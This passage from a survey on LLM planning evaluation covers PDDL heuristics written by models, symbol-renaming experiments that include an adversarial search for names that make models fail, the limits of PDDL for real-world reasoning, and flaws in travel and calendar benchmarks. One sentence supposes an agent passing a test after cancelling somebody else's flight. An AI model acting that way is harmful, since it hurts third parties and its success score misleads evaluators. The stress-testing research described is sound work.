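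The Blocksworld example is the swap from earlier, where A is on B, C is on D, and the goal is A on D and C on B. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gives 4 at the start. After the hand lifts C, the count is 3, but the heuristic also added 2 because C's destination is covered, which makes 5. Lifting A has the same result, so every useful action raised the estimate and the planner got stuck. Given its mistakes, the model wrote a version that detects when blocks are in each other's way and adds the 2 at the start. The estimate then falls from 6 to 5 after the first lift, so the planner can proceed.

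Producing a heuristic that worked on all the training tasks took an average of 3.4 attempts per domain. These heuristics solved 623 of the 900 test tasks in ten domains without search, while the earlier method solved 573 using the same model and a full search. The planner got stuck once in 2,700 runs, and its other failures came from reaching the five-minute time limit. The heuristics solved 69% of the tasks in the eight domains of the direct test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 68% of the 360 new tasks by writing out the plans.

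The gains are largest where a simple strategy exists. In Blocksworld, the same planner solved 77 of 90 tasks with the new heuristics and 23 with the standard one. In Sokoban, it solved 30 and 29, respectively. A model that writes code doesn't have to track every step of a thousand-step plan, but the search problem can still be hard.

Models can also write entire planners. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o repeatedly improve Python programs, each meant to solve every task in one domain. In eight domains, two of them new, the programs earned an average quality score of 0.91, against 0.93 for leading planners and 0.64 for a model that wrote the plans itself, reasoning step by step. The programs cost $1.82 per domain to generate and took about half a second per task.

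Results like these have changed what some planning researchers want from language models. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field is moving toward using models to generate planners, which then run with little or no help from the model. Seipp made a similar case in a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026). According to the abstract, the latest models beat even the strongest classical planners in several domains, but using a model as the planner is still rarely the best choice, because having it build parts of a planner is faster, cheaper and uses far less energy.

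For testing reasoning, the problem a model has to solve matters more than efficiency. A model can write a valid plan by considering only one instance, but to write a heuristic that never gets stuck, it has to find something true of instances it has not seen, including ones far larger than its examples. A program that solves fresh instances of an unfamiliar domain may therefore be better evidence that the model understands the rules than any single plan, as long as the model could not have copied the program from its training data.

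## Renaming symbols to separate reasoning from familiarity

A model may solve freshly generated tasks because its training text covered Blocksworld or Sokoban. To find out how much this familiarity helps, researchers rename the symbols in a task and leave everything else unchanged. Names don't affect the semantics of PDDL, so a planner finds the same plans apart from the new names, and a drop in a model's score measures how much the model relied on the original words.

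The new names have to be consistent. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested Blocksworld tasks whose goals used different words from their actions. The planner Fast Downward solved none of these, though it solved every task in the other Blocksworld variants. The paper's system, which uses a language model to match the two vocabularies, solved at least 98% of the mismatched tasks. Using the meanings of words can therefore help a system. Renaming experiments instead test cases where the words are uninformative or misleading.

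### Three ways to disguise an action

With random strings for names, the Blocksworld action `unstack` could look like this:

```
(:action vvkqe
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (rjwop ?x ?y) (tbsum ?x) (hkzid))
  :effect (and (nqafy ?x) (tbsum ?y)
               (not (rjwop ?x ?y)) (not (tbsum ?x)) (not (hkzid))))
```

Another method uses real words with the wrong meanings. The best-known example is Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues included in PlanBench. There, `unstack` becomes `feast`:

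```
(:action feast
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (province ?y)
               (not (craves ?x ?y)) (not (province ?x)) (not (harmony))))
```

A block "craves" the block beneath it, a clear block is a "province", and a block in the hand is in "pain". The six-action plan for the three blocks becomes `(feast c a)`, `(succumb c)`, `(attack b)`, `(overcome b c)`, `(attack a)`, `(overcome a b)`.

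Adversarial names come from a search for words that make models fail. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to invent them. Their tasks are in English, but in PDDL one of their versions of `unstack` would be:

```
(:action toddlerfrostingfibonacci
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (suddenlyfurnacesundermine ?x ?y)
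                     (molecularslaughteredhypnotic ?x)
                     (sophisticatedmagneticallyactivated))
  :effect (and (magnifiedplatorimshot ?x)
               (molecularslaughteredhypnotic ?y)
               (not (suddenlyfurnacesundermine ?x ?y))
               (not (molecularslaughteredhypnotic ?x))
               (not (sophisticatedmagneticallyactivated))))
```

### The choice of words matters

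*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on the same four-block puzzles under 20 different sets of names. The table shows some of the results.

| Names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| The ordinary names | 96% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
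| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

Random strings reduced performance the least, but this was because QwQ-32B identified the puzzle as Blocksworld in its reasoning and mapped each string to the usual action, which undermines the test. Its solutions took about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 under the Mystery names. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data. The invented words in the fifth row are equally meaningless, but with them the model did not recognise the puzzle and solved less than half as many problems as with random strings.

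Performance was worst with sets whose words fit together in another setting, such as gardening, or suggested the wrong action. In the `release` set, for example, "release" means picking a block up and "grasp" means putting it down. Some answers may also have failed because they reached the limit of 24,576 tokens, which was not far above the length of a typical successful answer.

A model's score under one set of names is a poor measure of how much it depends on words. Test designers can average scores over several sets of names, and they can draw new names for each test because a published set may end up in training data.

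*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested partial renaming on 40 Blocksworld instances, replacing some or all of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 instances with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. It never refused to answer, and its extra failures were malformed or impossible actions. Forty instances are too few to rank neighbouring levels, but each instance kept the same shortest plan length at every level, so the fall from 27 to 16 cannot come from harder puzzles.

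### What the strongest models lose

Corrêa and colleagues made a second copy of their 360 new tasks, replacing the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings.

| System | Original names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
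| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Models that solved more of the original tasks mostly had a smaller percentage drop when the symbols were renamed. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dropped only 12% although it solved fewer of the original tasks than GPT-5. With random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of the best planner.

Its loss of 14 tasks may be partly due to chance. It solved 34 Transport tasks with renamed symbols and 30 with the original names, and losing helpful names is unlikely to explain a gain. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are too large to be due to chance.

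Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Coverage does not measure token use, so the 6% drop understates how much the original names had helped.

### Recognising a domain without its names

Corrêa and colleagues searched the part of Gemini's reasoning that Google shows users for signs that the model had seen the tasks before. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. For example, it recognized Sokoban from the structure of a grid with pushable objects, even though every name was a random string.

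| | Domains | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognised | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 | 134 |

A model that recognises Blocksworld despite the renamed symbols can apply whatever it remembers about the domain, so renaming no longer removes its familiarity. If this explained Gemini's high score, the model should have lost much more in the domains it did not recognise. It lost seven tasks in each group, 7% of the recognised group and 5% of the other. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the model's ability "is not reducible to domain recall".

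This is good evidence against the simplest version of the recall explanation, but the two groups contain different kinds of domain. In Miconic and Spanner a simple strategy always works, and a model that finds it from the rules gains little from the names. Results also varied by domain, despite the equal totals. In the recognised group, Gemini lost seven tasks in Floortile alone, lost four more in Blocksworld and Sokoban, and gained four in Transport.

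The traces are also incomplete. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Google's public interface shows only a high-level summary of Gemini's thinking, so the model could have recognised Rovers without this appearing in the summary. In the same study, Gemini also treated an unordered list of `on` facts as a set of towers, probably because it knew Blocksworld, so the researchers reformulated the puzzle.

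Models have certainly had the chance to learn these domains. Katz and colleagues base their claim that frontier models have memorised PDDL on a contamination study by Hu and colleagues, who built *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for writing PDDL domains. The study used n-gram matching, which looks for short runs of words that two texts share, and put the new benchmark's contamination rate at 0.04, lower than the rates for earlier work. A memorised domain file gives a model the rules, which a planning prompt supplies anyway. Remembering a method for solving the domain would help more, but n-gram matching on the rules does not measure that.

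### Names chosen to make a model fail

Random strings are an arbitrary disguise, and other names might do more harm. Obadinma and Zhu searched for such names automatically:

1. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on vocabularies that had already caused many failures.
2. The small model proposed new names for all the actions, predicates and objects in a task.
3. A reasoning model, DeepSeek V3.2, tried to solve the renamed task.
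4. The small model earned a reward when DeepSeek failed, and a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. It lost points for duplicate or missing names.
5. Another model read DeepSeek's failed reasoning and noted which names had caused trouble. The small model received some of these notes in later rounds.

A solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. The researchers then tested the names on models that had played no part in the training. The three tasks were Blocksworld and two small grid worlds, Go To Object, in which an agent has to walk to an object, and Unlock, in which it has to fetch a key and open a door. The table gives the success rates for plans written in one attempt.

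| Task | Model | Original names | Random English words | Adversarial names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | DeepSeek R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go To Object | DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Both models lost more than 80% of their successes on Unlock, and DeepSeek R1 lost 70% on Go To Object. In Blocksworld, the losses were 63% and 57%. The adversarial names lowered o4-mini's success rate there barely more than random English words did, so the training that produced them added little.

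These scores show how badly a model can do when the names are chosen to defeat it. They don't show how much it usually depends on names. Obadinma and Zhu tested DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, but not the strongest models of 2026.

In one failed Blocksworld task with four blocks in a single pile, DeepSeek R1's plan began by lifting the third block off the top one. Its reasoning recognized that this action was impossible and raised the possibility that it had misidentified the objects, but the model submitted the plan anyway. R1 also corrected itself less often under vocabularies where most of its plans failed. On Go To Object, its reasoning contained about four expressions such as "wait" under those vocabularies, and about 34 under vocabularies where most plans succeeded.

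DeepSeek R1 solved 33% of the adversarial Blocksworld tasks with one attempt, and 76% when it had up to three attempts and was told each time a plan failed.

### Translating the names back

Obadinma and Zhu then asked whether the models understood the disguised rules at all. They had a model read a renamed task and guess the ordinary meaning of each name from its context. They then rewrote the task with those guesses and had the model solve it.

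On Go To Object, o4-mini's success rate rose from 60% to 98%, nearly its score with the original names. Another model judged that 82% of o4-mini's guesses matched the symbols' original meanings. The task already contained the information o4-mini needed, and it could extract that information when it had nothing else to do. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that models struggle to interpret names and plan at the same time.

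The result was weaker in Blocksworld, where o4-mini rose from 40% to 64% and DeepSeek R1 from 33% to 55%, both still well below their original scores of about 90%. The models recovered only about half of the names. The measure of recovery is rough, because the judging model had already counted about a third of the adversarial names as matching before any translation.

The test shows that the models could solve these tasks under some names, but not why the new names helped. Renaming `toddlerfrostingfibonacci` to "unstack" makes the task easier to read and also makes it look like Blocksworld again, which helps a model that remembers how to solve Blocksworld.

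### The dispute over what a drop means

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) take the most sceptical view in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. They accept that models nearly match planners on well-known domains, but attribute this to "world-knowledge exploitation rather than genuine symbolic reasoning", because performance collapses when the symbols are renamed.

"Collapse" fits GPT-4.1, which went from 20 tasks to none, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 6%. The paper's experiments do not rename anything. They test whether a model can tell which of several goals an agent is pursuing from some or all of its actions. In Blocksworld, GPT-4o's top guesses included the right goal 44% of the time after it saw a tenth of the actions and 41% after it saw all of them. GPT-5.4 improved from 53% to 77%, and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B from 63% to 99%. By this test, reliance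 on prior knowledge describes GPT-4o better than the newer models.

Katz and colleagues argue that renamed domains may not be a reliable way to evaluate a language model, because meaningless or misleading names may confuse it. A person who had to plan with names like `suddenlyfurnacesundermine` and `sophisticatedmagneticallyactivated` would also make more mistakes, but few people would conclude that the person couldn't reason.

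The experiments on QwQ-32B support this objection. Kharlapenko and colleagues altered the model's internal activations at the words for actions and predicates. Even random noise in the early layers improved its accuracy a little under the misleading names, which suggests that the words' ordinary meanings caused at least part of the drop in accuracy. Activations from later in the model's successful reasoning, after it had had time to work out what the words stood for, also helped.

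Confusing names explain only part of the failure on renamed tasks. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) tested GPT-4o on 100 Mystery Blocksworld tasks. The model wrote no correct plans itself, but a planner using PDDL files written by the model solved 70 of the tasks correctly. GPT-4o understood most of the tasks despite the strange names but could not plan with them. This evidence is limited, because a model can copy "craves" into a file without working out the word's role in the task.

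All of these studies compare familiar domains before and after renaming. In that comparison, a model loses three things at once: its memory of the domain, the everyday meaning of the words, and the ease of reading the task. To separate them, a researcher could write a new domain about as hard as Blocksworld, keep it private, and give both domains to a model twice, once with sensible names and once with short, distinct, meaningless ones. The researcher would also ask questions that require no planning, such as which actions are possible now. The explanations predict different results:

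| Cause of the drop | Plans in Blocksworld | Plans in the private domain | Questions about single actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can no longer recall the domain | Large drop | Small drop | Small drop |
| The words no longer supply common sense | Large drop | Large drop | Small drop |
| The names are hard to read | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |

The private domain is essential because a model cannot have memorized it, so renaming its symbols cannot disrupt recall. The closest existing substitute is the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not name. Its performance dropped only slightly on them, which is evidence against the recall explanation. But those domains have been public since at least 2023, so the model may have known them without naming them.

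## What PDDL leaves out of real-world reasoning

The renaming experiments change the words of a task but keep its world simple. The model still receives all the rules, and nothing happens except what those rules allow. Practical reasoning is harder because it involves complications that these tasks leave out. Some, such as actions that may fail, can be expressed in a richer formal language. Others arise before any formal model exists, because somebody has to decide which facts matter and what the person asking wants.

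### One delivery, six assumptions

A courier has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer's flat. In classical PDDL, the plan has three actions: load the parcel, drive to the flat, and hand the parcel over. The table lists the assumptions built into the PDDL files. It omits durations and quantities, which PDDL can already express.

| Assumption | What may happen on the delivery | Planning that allows for it | How to check an answer |
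|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state is fully known | The parcel is at one of two depots | Conformant planning | Run the plan from every possible start |
| Each action has one certain result | The customer is out | Non-deterministic and probabilistic planning | Follow every outcome, or estimate a success rate |
| Only the planner's actions change anything | Traffic builds up, or a neighbour takes the parcel in | RDDL, epistemic planning | Simulate the world, or track what each person knows |
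| The list of objects is complete | The box splits and the courier needs two bags | Planning with object creation | Run the plan with a growing list |
| The goal is an exact condition | "Before noon, if you can" | Planning with preferences | Calculate a score |
| The listed preconditions are complete | The building's lift is broken | None | No complete check |

**Unknown starting state.** Suppose the courier cannot find out which depot has the parcel. In conformant planning, a plan must work from every possible starting state. Here, the courier can load at depot A, drive to depot B, load there, drive to the flat and hand over the parcel. This plan needs a `load` action with a conditional effect, so that loading at the wrong depot does nothing. If the parcel's presence were a precondition, one of the two `load` actions would be impossible whichever depot held the parcel, and the plan would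 be invalid.

*The First Probabilistic Track of IPC*, an account of a 2004 contest, includes a well-known puzzle called "Bomb and Toilet". A bomb is in one of two packages, and dunking the right one in a toilet defuses it, so the safe plan is to dunk both.

A checker can run the courier's plan from both starting states, but with 20 parcels, each at one of two depots, there are 1,048,576 of them. Finding a plan also gets harder in theory, because deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, while deciding whether a plan exists in STRIPS without variables is PSPACE-complete.

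If the courier can phone the depots, the best plan has branches, because the next action depends on what the courier learns. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes open-loop planning, which fixes the whole sequence of actions from the first state, from closed-loop planning, which chooses each action after seeing the states so far. A plan file for VAL is open-loop. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) moves Blocksworld toward closed-loop planning by letting an agent act through software tools, replan after a failure, and work with incomplete information.

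**Uncertain results.** Non-deterministic planning lists the possible results of an action, and probabilistic planning also gives their probabilities. Younes and Littman (2004), in *PPDDL1.0*, extended PDDL with probabilities and rewards. Here is a delivery action modelled on the coin-flipping example in Younes's slides *Extending PDDL to Model Stochastic Decision Processes*:

```
(:action hand-over
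  :parameters (?p ?van ?flat)
  :precondition (and (in ?p ?van) (at ?van ?flat))
  :effect (probabilistic
            0.8 (and (delivered ?p) (not (in ?p ?van)))
            0.2 (missed ?p)))
```

A fixed list of actions no longer works well, because the courier should try again only if the customer was out. The solution is instead a policy, which gives an action for each state. To check a policy for a non-deterministic task, a program follows every possible result of every action the policy chooses. Katz and colleagues note that this takes time polynomial in the size of the policy, but the policy may be enormous. Even with ten parcels, each delivered or not, a policy written as a plain table has to cover 1,024 combinations.

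The test designer also has to decide what counts as success. No policy can guarantee delivery within a fixed number of attempts, because the customer may be out every time. A policy of trying again every day succeeds if the customer is eventually at home. With the probabilities above, and independent attempts, the chance of delivery is 80% after one attempt and 99.2% after three.

When a task has rewards, the best policy can depend on the probabilities. Suppose a courier earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 3 for each attempt. If the customer is at home with probability *p*, trying until the parcel is delivered earns 10 − 3/*p* points on average. That is 6.25 points when *p* is 0.8, but −5 when *p* is 0.2, so in the second case the courier should not try at all. The two tasks differ only in *p*, so a validator that ignored the probabilities would treat them alike.

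A program can calculate such averages exactly for small tasks, but for large ones it has to estimate them by simulation. In 100 simulated deliveries, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time will usually score between 72% and 88%. Distinguishing it from a policy that succeeds 82% of the time would take roughly 3,000 runs of each.

**Other events and other people.** Traffic may build up while the van is being loaded. A PPDDL file would have to include changes in traffic in the effects of every action. In RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, each variable instead has a function that gives its next value from the current state and actions (pyRDDLGym, *RDDL Language Description*). Traffic can then depend on earlier traffic, whatever the courier does. RDDL also allows states that the planner can only partly observe and any number of simultaneous actions (Sanner, 2014, *Introduction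 to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*). For the 2023 planning competition, the organisers of the *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* provided software that turns an RDDL description into a simulator for running a policy and adding up its rewards.

Real-world reasoning also involves people who know different things. Suppose a neighbour takes the parcel in, and the customer doesn't know where it is until the courier puts a card through the door. The card changes only what the customer knows. An author could add an ordinary fact, `(knows customer parcel-place)`, but would then have to write every consequence by hand. If the neighbour later gives the parcel to the caretaker, the customer's belief becomes false, but a validator will still count the fact as true unless some effect updates it. Epistemic planning represents the situations that each person considers possible. Before the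 card arrives, the customer may think that the parcel is at the depot, in the van or next door, and afterwards only one possibility remains. A checker has to update these sets for everyone after each action.

**New objects.** A PDDL instance lists every object, and no action can add one. If a courier's box splits and the courier needs two bags, the author must have listed two spare bags in advance. That works when the author foresees the split and can set an upper limit on the number of bags needed. Researchers have studied planning in which actions create objects. Checking a plan is still simple in this setting, but the number of possible states may be infinite.

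**Inexact goals.** Katz and colleagues list several kinds of planning with looser goals. Suppose the van has fuel for only one of two deliveries. A classical planner can only report that no plan delivers both. In oversubscription planning, the best plan achieves as much value as possible within the fuel limit. In net-benefit planning, the best plan maximises value minus cost. Other goals concern the whole journey, such as never leaving the parcel unattended, so a checker must test every state, not only the last. These goals are still exact once somebody has assigned the values, but assigning them is the hard part. A program can subtract fuel costs from the value of an early delivery, but it cannot find out how much the customer cares about getting the parcel by noon.

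### The precondition nobody listed

The last row of the table is different, because no richer language removes the assumption. The `hand-over` action requires the parcel to be in the van and the van to be at the flat. In reality, the lift must also work, the doorbell must ring, and the dog must be on a lead. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. His 1980 article *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of requirements becomes, somebody can think of another.

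McCarthy proposed a rule of conjecture called circumscription. The reasoner's general knowledge would include something like "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it". If the known facts don't imply an obstacle, the reasoner assumes there is none and makes a plan. If it later learns that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat can cross. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

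PDDL's closed-world assumption resembles this. If `drive` requires `(not (road-closed))`, adding `(road-closed)` to the initial state makes a valid plan invalid. But this only works if the domain's author thought of road closures. An author who didn't could use PPDDL to add a general 3% chance of failure. That would make the success rate more realistic, but the courier still wouldn't know what to do when the road is closed. McCarthy also doubted that probabilities were the answer, because people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they consider strange possibilities, let alone how likely those are.

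His main illustration is the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, a relative of the river crossing with actors and agents. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on either bank. The researcher Amarel described each state of the puzzle with three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The task is to get from 331 to 000, and one solution takes 11 crossings. There are only 32 possible triples, so the search is trivial for a computer.

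McCarthy was interested in the step from the English text to the three numbers. A solver might suggest walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If the bridge is forbidden, the solver might propose a helicopter, and if given the standard answer, might object that the boat could leak. Nobody can rule out every such possibility by adding sentences, yet people reach Amarel's version without effort. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to write into the puzzle that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it.

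A PDDL file lists all the objects in a problem, so a river-crossing puzzle has no bridge unless the file includes one. This is fair in a test of search or bookkeeping, but it means that whoever wrote the file has already done the common-sense part of the reasoning. At a real river, asking whether there is a bridge may be the most useful thing a person can do.

### Choices that come before the model

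To describe the courier's task in PDDL, the author has to decide what counts as an object. The parcel may be one object or the twelve bottles inside it, which matters if a bottle breaks. The author also has to decide which facts to include, and this depends on the contents, since temperature matters for insulin but not for a book. Finally, the author has to specify what the customer wants. `(delivered p1)` holds even if the courier leaves the parcel on a wet doorstep, unless the author thought to exclude that.

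Finally, somebody has to judge whether the finished PDDL model is right. A validator can't do this, because it checks the plan against the model, not against the real world. Tests that ask a language model to write PDDL from an English description do involve some of these modelling choices, but they grade the answer against a reference file in which the choices have already been made. A language model that sensibly added a rule about wet doorsteps could lose marks for it.

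### Planning tests in ordinary English

Some tests drop the formal model to get closer to everyday requests. In TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, an agent uses search tools to find flights, hotels and restaurants and plans a trip from a written request, which may include a budget and a preferred cuisine. Programs check the itinerary against the request and against some unstated common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. TravelPlanner therefore adds the search for information and the expectations that people leave unsaid, but those expectations come from a fixed list, so an agent gets no credit for meeting any others.

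Natural Plan, a Google benchmark from the same year, has three tasks: finding a meeting time that fits several people's calendars, meeting friends around a city, and planning a trip through cities with limited direct flights. The prompt includes all the calendars or flight connections, so, as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out, scores reflect planning and constraint handling, not tool use.

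In December 2025, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues reported in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that several examples in Natural Plan had "wrong or misleading" official answers. They had inspected the benchmark because their models did well on its calendar tasks but badly on its trip tasks. Some calendar tasks had more than one suitable slot but only one in the answer key. If everyone is free at 10:00 and at 14:00 and the key lists only 10:00, a model that answers 14:00 is marked wrong. A PDDL validator for the same task would accept either time.

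Natural Plan's trip-planning task counts the day of a flight as a day in both cities, so three days in Rome and four in Paris make a six-day trip. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini counted the flight day only for the city of departure, which makes the same trip seven days long. La Malfa and colleagues consider the double counting reasonable for some trips but not for a ten-hour journey.

A later version of the paper has results for newer models. The table gives the scores of two models working alone, averaged over three runs of 50 problems per task.

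| Test | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, average of four domains | 27.8% | 97.6% |
| Natural Plan, calendars | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Natural Plan, meetings | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Natural Plan, trips | 5.3% | 98.4% |

The models score about the same on meetings but differ by 93 points on trips, which looks more like a difference in how they read the question than in ability. When GPT-5.4 translated the tasks into PDDL and used a planner, its PlanBench average rose to 97.5%, but its trip score was 3.3%. That fits a misread rule, since a planner solves whatever problem it is given. La Malfa and colleagues do not report which convention GPT-5.4 used, so this remains a guess.

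Gemini's score also shows that a model can match the answer key. If a request says that the whole trip lasts six days, the numbers add up only when the travel day counts twice. A good solver can then work out the convention from the request, whereas a key that omits correct meeting times is wrong. The whole table is also open to doubt, because the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare each answer with the official one, and they warn that a judge may be unable to solve the task it is judging.

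Labelling impossible requests is also harder without a formal model. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a travel benchmark, had three language models label requests as feasible or not and kept only those on which all three agreed. The researchers then removed ambiguous requests by hand, which left 100. Three people labelled these independently, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's label on 97. This agreement is good, but removing ambiguous requests must have raised it, and such requests are common in real life.

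Tests in which agents use websites, operating systems or household simulators are even more realistic. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes REALM-Bench, a simulator with eleven scenarios, such as supply chains and disaster response, in which testers can set how often something disrupts the plan. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that the rules of such tests are implicit in the software, and that a script usually checks only the final result. A failure may come from a confusing interface or missing knowledge as easily as from poor planning, and a success does not show that every step was allowed. For example, an agent could pass by booking the right flight even if it had first cancelled somebody else's.

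### "Plan a quiet weekend for my parents"

Some researchers conclude that open-ended planning is a different problem from the one PDDL describes. As Katz and colleagues summarise the argument, nobody specifies the states and actions in everyday requests, goals change along the way, and no file explains what each action does. Judging answers by strict validity may therefore penalise systems that people find useful. Katz and colleagues disagree, but accept that the objection is strongest when a task has no exact meaning, so answers can't be marked simply right or wrong. They reply that such a task lies outside standard planning until someone formalises it, and that researchers should find a well-defined variant whose answers a program can check.

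The request for a quiet weekend has no dates, budget or list of places, and it leaves "quiet" undefined. A well-defined variant might set these conditions:

- The trip lasts two days and one night and costs at most £400.
- Every hotel, restaurant and attraction comes from a given list and is open at the time of the visit.
- No journey between stops takes more than an hour.
- No place has a noise rating above 2 out of 5.

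Most of this is worth checking whatever "quiet" means, because a closed restaurant would spoil the parents' weekend either way. Such mistakes are common. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) examined 180 outputs of travel-planning agents by hand. The plans were usually complete and in the right format, but the agents often ignored whether the traveller could realistically visit the places or would want to, and most of the plans were not directly usable. A program could have caught at least the impossible visits.

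The noise rating is harder to defend. "Quiet" might mean few people, early nights or no visits from relatives. A father who loves steam engines may find a day on a heritage railway more restful than one in a silent garden. A plan could therefore meet all four conditions and bore both parents, or break the noise limit and suit them perfectly. The program can show which condition a plan breaks, but it can't show that the weekend would be a good one.

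A thoughtful human planner would probably first ask something like whether the parents mind stairs. In the variant above, a question would get no credit because it isn't an itinerary. A richer variant could make the parents' tastes a hidden part of the state and let the planner learn them by asking. This is a standard kind of partially observable planning, so Katz and colleagues' advice goes further here than it first seems to. But the author would have to list all the tastes the parents might have and all the questions worth asking, and would run into the qualification problem again.

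Strict validity also treats small and large faults alike. An itinerary with one café that closes on Sundays fails just like one that sends the parents to the wrong country. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each plan two marks: whether it is fully correct, and a grade from 0 to 1 that is lower for more serious faults. When models had to write a complete plan before acting, 19.5% of GPT-4o's plans were fully correct, but its average grade was 0.62. If the correct plans were all graded 1, the others averaged about 0.53, so many were far from worthless. GPT-5 had 74.5% fully correct and an average grade of 0.91. A language model gave both marks, a practice that Katz and colleagues call unreliable for planning.

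The disagreement is over whether choosing the well-defined variant is part of the ability being tested. If a researcher wants to know whether a model can plan around trains, opening hours and a budget, the variant loses little and makes the answers trustworthy. If the researcher wants to know whether the model can work out what these parents would enjoy, the test's author has already done the part that matters by writing the variant. A benchmark could test both by having a program check the definite conditions and the parents judge the rest, as long as it reports the two results separately.

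### Whether PDDL scores predict practical success

No published study appears to compare models' scores on PDDL tasks with their success at practical agent work, so there is no direct evidence on whether a PDDL score predicts how well a model will run errands, manage software or book travel.

Several studies come close to testing whether skill at PDDL planning carries over to practical work. Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans lead to better results on 400 tasks from ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, where agents work with simulated tools. Three models either acted directly, planned first, or planned and then improved the plan with the benchmark's guidance. The improved plans raised all three models' execution scores. This is evidence that planning matters for practical work, but the plans were not in PDDL and a language model graded them. It is still unknown whether a model that can stack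 400 blocks also writes better plans for using tools.

*APTBench* (2025) compared scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems with scores on agent tests, including software repair and customer service. Most of the correlations were weak, and many were negative. The negative correlations do not show that mathematical ability makes an agent worse, since they can arise by chance when the models compared are few or closely matched. None of the general tests covered planning, so the result does not apply directly to PDDL, but it does show that a good score on a written test may not carry over to agent tasks.

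In La Malfa and colleagues' table, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are 70 points apart on PlanBench but about one point apart on Natural Plan's meetings. This is weak evidence that PDDL scores are a poor guide even to another written planning test, because it covers only two models. GPT-5.4's PlanBench score is also suspiciously low, since the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6% in the same study. A difference in settings or marking may explain it.

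Another approach is to train a model on formal planning tasks, as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* did using feedback from a solver, and then test it on Natural Plan without further training. This design can show whether practice on formal tasks causes improvement elsewhere, which a correlation cannot. However, Natural Plan involves no acting, which can be harder for models than planning even on formal tasks. All four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested did worse when they acted step by step than when they wrote out a whole plan.

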